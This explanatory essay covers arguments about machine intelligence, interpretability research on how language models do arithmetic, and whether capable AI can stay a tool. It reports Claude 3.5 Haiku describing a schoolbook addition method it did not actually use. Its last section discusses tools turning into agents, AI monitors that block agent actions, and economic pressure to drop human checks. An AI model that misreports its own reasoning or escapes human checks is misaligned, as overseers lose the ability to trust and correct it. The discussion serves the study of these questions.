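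A computing machine can handle a huge number of situations with very little memory. Turing estimated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, although its memory held only about 165,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. Short rules determine what the machine does in each of those states, which are too numerous for any table to list.

No real system that can converse on any subject is a table like Block's. A language model has to compute its replies to sentences nobody has written before, and it is much smaller than a list of all the answers would be. It may still have memorized a great deal, and its methods may be crude.

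Block's machine would behave intelligently without being intelligent, so behaviour can't define intelligence. This is true even though the machine's table would be too large to exist, because a definition should also be right about imaginary cases. Behaviour is more useful as evidence of intelligence, since no real machine could use such a table to fake every conversation.

### The charge that language models are parrots

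In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means involving chance. They meant that a model strings words together based on how words were combined in its training text, without reference to meaning.

Turing also noted that examiners use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. When the examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well, the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought most critics would stop calling such a machine an easy trick if its answers stayed this good.

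The parrot charge combines Searle's claim about meaning with a claim about ability that evidence can test. One reader at Leiter Reports argues that language models can fill gaps between examples they have seen but can't extrapolate beyond them. In the reader's view, they could write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, but they couldn't come up with "Eleanor Rigby" or an original proof.

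Another reader replies that this distinction is hard to apply to data with a very large number of dimensions. Suppose someone measures a single property of 100 random examples. A new example from the same source will fall outside their range only 2 times in 101. With 1,000 independent properties, the chance that the new example is inside the range on all of them is

(99/101)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion. By this standard, almost everything a model does with new text is extrapolation, so the word doesn't mark a limit on what models can do.

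Original proofs are a clearer test. A paper that a reader quotes in the same discussion reports AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. After the first announcements, researchers found that several of the supposedly new solutions were already in the literature, which was a good reason for caution early in the year. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, if correct, is much harder to dismiss as repetition because there was no known proof to repeat.

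Developers train language models to predict text. *Against LLM Reductionism* accepts that this profoundly affects their output, but the training method doesn't settle how a trained model works. Someone who had to predict the last line of thousands of sums might start by memorizing and end up learning to add.

Chen and colleagues reject the parrot charge. They also reply to critics who think that language limits what AI can know, calling language "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes this and objects that the text only seems to express knowledge because a reader interprets it that way. He compares a model to someone who gives a briefing on astrophysics without having mastered it and sounds learned to anyone who doesn't know the subject. This comparison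 is a good reason to have an astrophysicist ask the questions, as in Turing's oral exam, but it doesn't show that a model would fail.

### Whether a perfect imitation would still be an imitation

Chen and colleagues treat intelligence as the best explanation of everything language models can do. This approach deals with lookup tables fairly well, since a table that can't exist doesn't explain how any real system behaves. The philosopher Edward Feser thinks the whole approach is mistaken.

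Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, first objects to Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence. He argues that defining intelligence by "cognitive tasks" is circular if a cognitive task is just one that requires intelligence. He also argues that the definition is too broad to show that AI is more than an imitation, because a mere imitation would satisfy it. Similarly, a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold, because pyrite is yellow too. Feser would define intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He regards skill at mathematics or language as a result of intelligence, not as intelligence itself.

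Feser then compares AI to stage magic. Nobody needs to weigh the evidence on whether the magicians Penn and Teller have supernatural powers, because they use sleight of hand and illusion, and improving their tricks only makes the illusion more convincing. He argues that computers likewise respond only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meaning, so all their apparent intelligence is simulated, however convincing it becomes.

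Feser is right that Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't settle the dispute. But chemists can tell pyrite from gold because the two behave differently in tests, and he doesn't propose a test that an intelligent machine would pass and a perfect imitation would fail. His comparison with magic works only if we know that physical processes can't produce understanding, as we know that sleight of hand isn't supernatural, and that is what he needs to prove. Neurons also respond to electrical and chemical signals, not to what those signals mean. If that rules out understanding in computers, it should also rule it out in brains. Feser might accept this, since his book *Immortal Souls* defends a traditional view of human nature. Searle can't, because he thinks that brains produce understanding. He needs to explain what brains have that computers lack, and his term "causal powers" names it without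 explaining it.

Salvaggio argues instead that because engineers design language models to produce language that looks like a thinking person's, it is circular to treat that appearance as evidence of thought. A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but he thinks the evidence doesn't show that it does.

A reader at Leiter Reports makes a similar point about fruit. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant, but not if they know that many people have been making convincing fakes. The same point answers part of Turing's defence of his test. He argued that if we could know that a machine thinks only by being that machine, we could know that another person thinks only by being that person, and that people avoid this conclusion through a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. But we have better grounds than politeness, since other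 people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did.

Knowing that a system was built to give a certain impression is a reason to test it harder, but it doesn't prove the impression is false. Law students train to pass the bar exam, and many learn law by doing so.

### Functionalism

Much of this dispute depends on functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, just as a doorstop is whatever holds a door open, whether it is made of rubber or brick. For them, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes someone distressed and eager to get away. An alien without neurons could be in pain if it had a state with this role, and perhaps a computer could too.

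Salvaggio describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. That is closer to behaviourism, because functionalists also care about what happens between the input and the output. In a person, for example, the belief that it is raining combines with the wish to stay dry and a memory of where the umbrella is. Block's machine has no states that combine like this, because it only tracks its place in a list. A functionalist can therefore agree that the machine isn't intelligent, even if it talks well.

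The Chinese Room threatens functionalism because the program in the rulebook can have any internal organization a functionalist asks for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similar cases involving many people. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours, and the next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese. Block imagined the people of China phoning each other in a pattern that copies the neurons of a brain in pain. It seems hard to believe that the nation as a whole would be in pain.

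It is just as hard to see how a brain produces thought, though. Three centuries ago, Gottfried Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. A visitor to a brain of that size would see cells releasing chemicals and nothing that looked like a thought. Since people do think, our failure to see how small parts could add up to thinking isn't good evidence that they can't.

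The two sides disagree about whether a computer could think or only simulate thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on the view Searle called weak AI, a computer only simulates thought, much as it can simulate the weather. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but if a computer simulates a clerk adding 7 and 5, the 12 it produces is as good as the clerk's. Functionalism implies that understanding is like the sum, so a program with the right organization would have it, whereas Searle's view implies that understanding is like the storm, so no program could have it.

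Tests of behaviour can't decide between functionalism and the view that calculation is never intelligence, since both sides can accept that the machine behaves perfectly. Even if functionalism is true, today's language models may not understand anything, because their internal states may not play the right roles.

### When behaviour is enough

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that what matters is what a computer can do. Cycleback reports in *Examining the Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence* that McCarthy expected philosophical objections to have no more effect on AI research than the philosophy of science generally has on science.

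He was right as far as work is concerned. Suppose two bookkeeping systems behave alike in every circumstance, down to making the same mistakes, but only one understands what it is doing. An employer could swap them without anyone noticing, so they can do the same work. Salvaggio accepts something close to this for programming, because code either runs or it doesn't.

The difference could still matter in other ways. If one of the systems could suffer, it might be wrong to treat it as just a tool, and Cycleback notes that sentience matters in both ethics and law. People may also care who or what they are dealing with. Salvaggio doubts that a machine can offer a lonely person real company, and he asks how it could write as if it had felt a police baton in its back. Someone who wants a witness to police brutality wants a person who was there, even if a machine could produce the same words.

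In practice, an employer can observe two systems in only a limited number of cases, and systems that agree in all of them may differ in the next, like the two that were equally good at three-digit sums but not at longer ones. Even an employer who doesn't care whether a machine understands has a reason to find out how it gets its answers, because that helps predict where it will fail.

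## How language models do arithmetic

Addition is a good task for finding out how a machine gets its answers. Calculators do it too, the right answers are undisputed, and researchers can examine a language model's internal numbers while it adds. The model might have stored the answers to a huge number of sums, like a table with an entry for every pair of numbers. It might instead add column by column, as a calculator does, or use some other method.

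### How a calculator adds

Digital circuits usually add in binary, which has only the digits 0 and 1. From right to left, the columns are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The number 11 is therefore 1011 (8 + 2 + 1), and 6 is 0110 (4 + 2). In each column, the circuit takes the two digits and the carry from the column to the right. It writes 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and carries 1 to the next column if at least two are.

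| Column worth | Digit of 11 | Digit of 6 | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Reading the written digits from the bottom up gives 10001, which is 16 + 1 = 17. The same two rules work in every column, so longer numbers need only more columns. The result is always correct as long as the hardware works and has room for it.

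### Addition by turning dials

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network that alternates two kinds of layers. Attention layers copy information from one place in the text to another. The layers between them process the information at each place, using neurons much like the carry detector described earlier.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer with a single layer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed point, as hours do on a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe this as the origin of the "Clock" algorithm. The network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles using their sines and cosines:

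cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For nine o'clock plus five hours, the angles are 270° and 150°, so the cosine of the result is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, which is two o'clock. Nobody programmed this method into the network. Other researchers found that some networks trained on the same task use a different method.

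Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for something similar in three medium-sized language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. Inside the models, each number has a position on a line and on four circles, which can be pictured as dials that go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100. (A line combined with a circle makes a helix, which is what they call the whole shape.) To add 36 and 59, the model in effect turns each dial from its position for 36 by the amount for 59:

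| Dial goes round every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which have the same position on every dial. The other dials are useful because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the last one, where a small error would give the wrong answer. On the dial of 10 they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. The model never carries anything from one column to the next.

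A pattern inside a network may have no effect on its output, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested the helix using activation patching. They ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced its internal representation of the first number with one from a different sum, and measured how strongly this pushed the model towards the other answer. Inserting only the helix produced about 86% of the effect of inserting the full representation. Removing the helix hurt the model's addition roughly as much as removing the whole representation did. The helix accounted for less of the effect in some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 and rounding down, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

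### A vote among partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models use no proper algorithm. The team first used patching to find the parts of Llama 3-8B that matter for arithmetic. These parts alone reproduced 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer's neurons) were enough for arithmetic.

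Most of these neurons seem to follow a partial rule. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a more likely answer. For 226 − 68, this neuron and others with different rules respond, and the model answers 158 because more rules promote it than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in this way. They also report that switching off a few of the rules that apply to a problem greatly reduces accuracy on it. They call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

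This may describe much the same thing as the dials. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a partial rule, but its response could also depend on the dial of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled individual neurons in GPT-J using the helix. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. Turning a dial is an exact method in theory, but GPT-J gets nearly one in five of these sums wrong, so it either carries out the method badly or combines it with a cruder one.

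### A rough path and a precise path

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a similar division of labour in a commercial model. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable network trained to imitate them, then traced which parts influenced which. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes this method.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

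The part that responds to 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same part helped predict the year 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the part for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on a stored list of sums, because it uses the same small piece of arithmetic in unrelated contexts.

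When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced its computation again for this version of the question and found the same two paths, with no sign of the schoolbook method.

The model could have given this explanation without lying. It learned to explain sums from text in which people usually describe the schoolbook method. It learned to add through a separate process that rewarded correct predictions, and nothing in its training made its explanations match how it adds. One example doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong, but it does show that a plausible explanation can be false even when the answer is right.

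### Where the carries go wrong

Longer numbers are a harder test because a model normally writes the leftmost digit first, while carries come from the right. Compare these two sums:

147 + 251 = 398

147 + 255 = 402

When the tens digits of two numbers are 4 and 5, they add up to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer depends on whether the ones digits produce a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that the models it tested look only one digit ahead when deciding whether to carry. This usually works for adding two numbers, but the models fail when a carry depends on another carry further to the right.

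Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of what such errors look like inside a model. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and found that it seems to represent the carry as a continuous quantity instead of a whole number. To calculate this quantity for any column, take the sum of the digits one place to the right and divide it by 10, divide the sum two places to the right by 100, and so on, then add up the results. For the hundreds column in the two examples, this gives

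147 + 251: 9/10 + 8/100 = 0.98

147 + 255: 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02

The correct carry is the whole-number part, so it is 0 for the first sum and 1 for the second. But 0.98 and 1.02 are both close to 1, so a little noise in the model's estimate could push either across that boundary. The model would then answer 498 for the first sum or 302 for the second. In Wen and colleagues' data, the errors cluster near such boundaries.

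More capable models make the same kind of mistake. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most models already made some errors at 20 digits. Many errors were "close carries", where the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In many others, the model added the numbers as if their columns were misaligned. These two types accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

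The close-carry errors look largely independent of one another, so even a low error rate matters in long sums. A sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 close carries, so a model that gets 2% of them wrong would get all 15 right only 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74% of the time. Unlike a calculator, GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its software cuts numbers into groups of three digits, and the leftover one or two digits seem to cause errors.

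Networks can learn exact arithmetic, so these errors come from how general models have learned to add. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer trained only to add, which developed separate circuits for awkward cases such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through every column. Only 0.002% of five-digit sums are like that, so a model that learns from ordinary text would rarely see one. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network of 321 weights that multiplies exactly, even when the numbers are 683 times longer than those it was trained on. The digits are laid out so that each step involves only neighbouring cells.

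### Neither a table nor a calculator

The models have learned pieces of arithmetic that apply to many new cases, and they combine these pieces in a way that is usually right. A table of stored sums can't explain why one part of Claude 3.5 Haiku handles 6 and 9 in sums, star tables and citations, or why a small intervention changes the prediction in the way arithmetic requires. The models' errors also count against a calculator's method, because they cluster where carrying and not carrying are almost equally likely.

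This conclusion is provisional because most of the detailed studies examined small or old models on short sums, and nobody has published a comparable account of the strongest current systems. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) considers Anthropic's results suggestive rather than definitive, and knows of no study that has shown that a model trained to reason in writing uses a conventional algorithm.

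Dalton's experiments show how hard it is to tell whether a model uses carries. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal numbers, could identify the carries in Olmo-3-7B. If the model used the information the probe detected, changing that information should change the answer to match. Dalton tested this on 64 pairs of problems where a different carry should alter only one digit. Swapping the internal numbers directly never produced the expected answer, and a more refined method did so at most 12.5% of the time. The carry may be spread across the network in a way these methods can't reach, or the model may not use a carry in the ordinary sense.

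### Why written steps help

Whatever method a model uses, it can do only a limited number of steps in a row each time it runs. Each run passes the input through a fixed number of layers, 36 in Qwen3-4B, and produces one piece of text. A layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. If each step takes a layer, a single run of Qwen3-4B can't complete a chain of 100 steps that each depend on the one before.

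Arithmetic sometimes allows a shortcut, as when fast adding circuits work out the carries for whole groups of columns at once. Bie and colleagues point out that modern networks can in principle do basic arithmetic exactly. But networks have to learn a shortcut in training, and the results suggest that they usually haven't learned a reliable one.

Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit. The model runs again for each new piece of text, so one that writes 500 pieces before its answer gets 500 × 36 = 18,000 layers of processing in sequence. The text also stores intermediate results, as the paper did for Turing's human computer, so no single run has to do more than a small step. To multiply 62 by 79, a model can write

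9 × 62 = 558

70 × 62 = 4,340

558 + 4,340 = 4,898

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the memory a model needs for multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits when it doesn't write out the steps, but stays about the same when it does. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks long multiplication down further, into operations as small as multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit and placing it to the left of the others.

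Models vary widely in how well they multiply when they have to answer at once. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models do 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.7% and GPT-5.5 at 98.5%. They warn against treating this as a ranking, since they couldn't control how each company ran its model, but the best scores show that some recent models can do a good deal of multiplication without written steps. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so it seems unlikely that these models memorized most of the products, though nobody has looked inside them to check. In smaller experiments, reported in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng found that models learn multiplication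 through increasingly complex shortcuts, starting with patterns that depend on only a few digits. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied.

The effect of written steps is clearest in models trained from scratch. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on multiplication examples, only some of which included worked steps. When only 10% or 25% of the examples had steps, the models' most likely answers stayed near 0% correct. With more random sampling, accuracy in some runs rose to about the proportion of examples with steps, presumably because the models wrote out the steps about that often. After further training that rewarded correct answers, accuracy reached 100%.

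General models benefit less reliably from writing out their steps. Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B after three successive stages of training and found that written steps significantly improved its addition only after the last stage, when they raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Dalton then gave each version the steps that the others had written. All three versions did better with steps from the final version, so some of the improvement came from better steps rather than a better ability to use them.

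Written steps can also contain mistakes. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and got both partial products right, but wrote their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. Because a reader can see where the error occurred, steps that a model writes before its answer are more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, though the model may still ignore some of them.

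### Handing the sum to a calculator

The most reliable solution is not to have the language model do the sum. Its developers train it to output a request in an agreed form, and the harness sends the request to a calculator or runs it as a program. Suppose a caterer asks how many boxes to order for 1,284 guests who will each get 3 sandwiches, if a box holds 48. The model and the harness would go through these steps:

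1. The model recognizes that the question needs an exact calculation.
2. It writes a line of code, such as `print(1284 * 3 / 48)`, marked as something to run.
3. The harness stops the model, runs the code and adds the result, 80.25, to the model's input.
4. The model continues from there and answers that the caterer needs 81 boxes.

Bie and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually wrote a short program, and it was the only system they tested whose accuracy didn't drop significantly as the numbers got longer. Its remaining errors occurred when the model failed to use the tool or miscopied the result, not because the tool calculated wrongly.

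A calculator can do only the arithmetic in the caterer's problem. The model has to work out from ordinary language that it should multiply by 3 and divide by 48, and it has to recognize that the caterer can only order whole boxes. If it chooses the wrong operation, the answer will be wrong even if the calculation is correct. The model also has to decide whether it needs the calculator at all, which may be difficult because its account of its own arithmetic can be false.

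In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London said that the systems behind recent mathematical successes are no longer language models on their own, because they are connected to software that follows explicit logical rules. He is right that these successes don't show what a language model could do alone. But if the test is who solves the task, the model is still solving it, just as an accountant who uses a calculator for the sums is still doing the accounts.

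Bie and colleagues accept that a tool can probably fix arithmetic, but they doubt that fixing weaknesses one at a time will lead to a reliable general system, because people can't anticipate all of them. Addition is unusually easy to fix, since everyone knows what the right answer is and a calculator can supply it. If a model's judgement about a contract goes wrong in borderline cases, as its carrying does in addition, no similar tool can supply the right answer.

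Handing the sum to a program also makes the answer easier to check, at least for arithmetic. The harness can record the code it ran and the result, so the caterer doesn't have to rely on the model's own account. Anyone can read the code, see whether it is the right sum, and run it again.

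## Whether a capable AI can remain a tool

When a language model uses a calculator, the harness runs the calculation and returns the result. A harness can also send emails or make payments for a model, so the system can do more than answer questions. It would become a rival if it acted on goals of its own that conflicted with people's. One way to prevent that is to keep the AI a tool, which reports its results to a person and takes no action itself. People have argued for more than a decade about whether a very capable AI could remain a tool.

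### Reporting an action or executing it

The best-known case for tools is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was explaining why he wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AGI. The institute seemed to assume that an AGI would be an agent pursuing a goal, and he thought it had neglected the possibility of an AGI that is a tool.

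His example is Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program doesn't try to get the driver to go anywhere, so there is no reason to expect it to mislead. Karnofsky describes the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in the second of two steps:

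| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would score best, given the existing data | Calculate which action would score best, given the existing data |
| 2 | Summarize the calculation for a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives | Execute the action |

He thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all existing software. He also suspected, though not confidently, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them. If so, programmers could leave out the instruction to act, and he concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

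Karnofsky anticipated two objections. The first was that a tool would have to act to collect data. He replied that it could take its data as fixed and recommend collecting more, and that people could gradually stop reviewing kinds of requests that had proved reliable. The second was that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their competitors. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that wouldn't use the Institute's safety research either, so the remedy was to stop such people from launching unsafe agents.

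The reply about data is sensible, but it also describes how a tool could gradually become an agent. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, asks how anyone could stop people from making tools into agents this way, since each small step may look reasonable at the time.

If it is easy to replace "execute" with "summarize" in Karnofsky's table, it is just as easy to switch them back. A language model can write a command to delete a file, but the file is deleted only if the harness runs the command instead of just displaying it. So whether a system is a tool depends mostly on how people have set it up, and someone else can set it up differently.

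### Competence, generality and autonomy together

Anthony Aguirre argued in 2025 that the danger lies where high competence, high generality and high autonomy meet. His reasoning is easiest to follow with examples:

| System | Competence | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Very high at arithmetic | Very low | None |
| High-speed trading program | High at its own trades | Very low | High, since it places orders without approval |
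| Question-answering system | High | High | Low, since it only answers when someone asks |
| General agent | High | High | High |

If a system lacks generality, autonomy or competence, people have a natural means of control. The trading program can't do anything except trade. The question-answering system relies on people to carry out its recommendations. An agent that was general and autonomous but incompetent would probably be easy to catch and stop. A system with all three properties could act on many kinds of problem, including how to get round people's attempts to restrain it.

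A system with only two of the three properties can still do serious damage. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $400 million in less than an hour. But the software did nothing to stop the firm from switching it off. Aguirre's claim is therefore more convincing about losing control of an AI than about accidents in general.

The word "autonomy" also covers both how much a system does without approval and how many of the steps it chooses itself. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* sees no more agency in a trading program than in a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens a door. The shotgun acts without anyone's approval, but it chooses nothing. Another commenter firmly classes a driverless car as an agent, presumably because it has to work out how to reach its destination. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who grade systems by generality, also rate how complex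 a system's goals are and how much it can affect its surroundings, which is where the shotgun would get its highest rating.

Morris and colleagues grade an AI system's autonomy by the role people give it. From least to most autonomous, the levels are "no AI", tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A tool automates parts of a task that a person controls throughout. A consultant does substantial work, but only when someone asks. An agent works with full autonomy. They point out that greater ability makes the later roles possible but not necessary. For example, a cautious lawyer could use a model as a consultant while another firm uses the same model as an agent.

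### Intelligence that waits for questions

A tool AGI is only possible if general intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Chen and colleagues argue that it doesn't, in reply to critics who say that language models can't be intelligent because they don't form goals or start anything unprompted. They compare an intelligent system without autonomy to the oracle at Delphi, which they imagine answering accurately, but only when asked. The fact that people usually have both intelligence and autonomy doesn't show that one requires the other.

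This argument seems right about what "intelligence" means. If a doctor diagnosed every patient correctly but spoke only when asked a question, nobody would doubt the doctor's intelligence. But it doesn't show how to produce an oracle. The doctor learned medicine partly by treating patients, and a machine might also need to learn by acting.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions whether advanced AI has to resemble a single mind. Earlier writers had mostly pictured a superintelligence as a rational agent, an idealized model of a human decision-maker. Drexler starts instead from how people develop AI systems and what the systems do, which is perform tasks as services. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Together they could do as much as a general agent, and they could improve as developers automated more of AI research.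 None of them would need a goal beyond its own task. Agents would be one product among others that people could choose to build.

A large company already works somewhat like this, since no employee can do everything the company does. But someone has to combine the services, and that may be the job people most want to hand over. A translation service is enough for a customer who wants a translation, but a customer who wants an AI to start and run a business wants a general agent, because the AI would have to decide which services to use.

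Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a more specific kind of tool. His "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain the available data and one that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to have accurate beliefs and not to bring about any result in the world. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

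Bengio would also use such a system to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the harness would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit, such as 1 in 1,000. This is promising because a machine can check an action much faster than a person can. However, the Scientist AI would have to understand the consequences at least as well as the agent did. It would also have to make different mistakes from the agent, because the check wouldn't catch errors caused by a false belief they shared.

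### What a report can leave out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky later in 2012. He argued that a safe tool would be much harder to build than it sounds and would need largely the same expertise as a safe agent, though he didn't argue that tools were a bad idea.

Yudkowsky's main point was that "summarize the calculation for a person" is a description in English, and nobody had said how a program would do it. Google Maps can explain a route by drawing a line on a map, but a chess program's choice of move comes from a tree with billions of positions. If a program recommended a DNA sequence that would make a cancer-curing protein, nobody could verify by looking at the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. The person would have to trust the answer or do experiments.

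A program that selects explanations also needs a way to score them, and the obvious methods can go wrong. If programmers reward a forecasting system for predictions that come true, it might forecast a bank's failure because publishing the forecast would start a run that makes the bank fail. If they reward good outcomes instead, the best-scoring message could be a false one that leads people to do something useful. In both cases the system only reports, but it affects the world through its readers. Bengio's emphasis on accurate beliefs doesn't solve this problem by itself, since the bank forecast would be accurate. The designers also have to ensure that training doesn't reward the system for making its own forecasts true.

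Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, which makes Yudkowsky's worry about explanations more concrete. Karnofsky expected a tool to make its reasoning transparent, and a chatbot can fail to do this even for a two-digit sum.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool can lead to an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. For many goals, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could instead involve the owner constantly consulting the tool and always following its advice.

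Despite the title, the tool can recommend an agent without wanting anything, because the plan only has to score well. In a mild case, a shop owner asks a chatbot for the quickest way to deal with routine emails, and it recommends an AI agent, which may well be good advice. Some commenters reply that a person can ask for a finite task and tell the system to stop afterwards. The system would stop, but the owner would still have the plan and could carry it out.

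### The limit set by a human check

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will prevail over tool AIs because they will be more economically useful and more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which concerns the effect of speeding up one part of a process. Let h be the share of the time that a human check takes, and suppose that an AI does everything else s times faster than before. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

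1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

However large s becomes, this can never exceed 1 ÷ h. If the check takes half the time, removing all other delay can only double the speed. If it takes a tenth, the gain is at most tenfold:

| Speed of everything else | Check takes half the time | Check takes a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.8 times faster overall | 5.3 times faster overall |
| 100 times faster | 1.98 times faster overall | 9.2 times faster overall |
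| Instant | 2 times faster overall | 10 times faster overall |

The pressure to drop human checks grows as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 10 of which a person spends checking the work. Dropping the check would raise output by only about 11%, which may not be worth the risk. If an AI then cuts the other 90 minutes to 0.9, the check takes up 10 of the remaining 10.9 minutes, and dropping it would make the work about 12 times faster.

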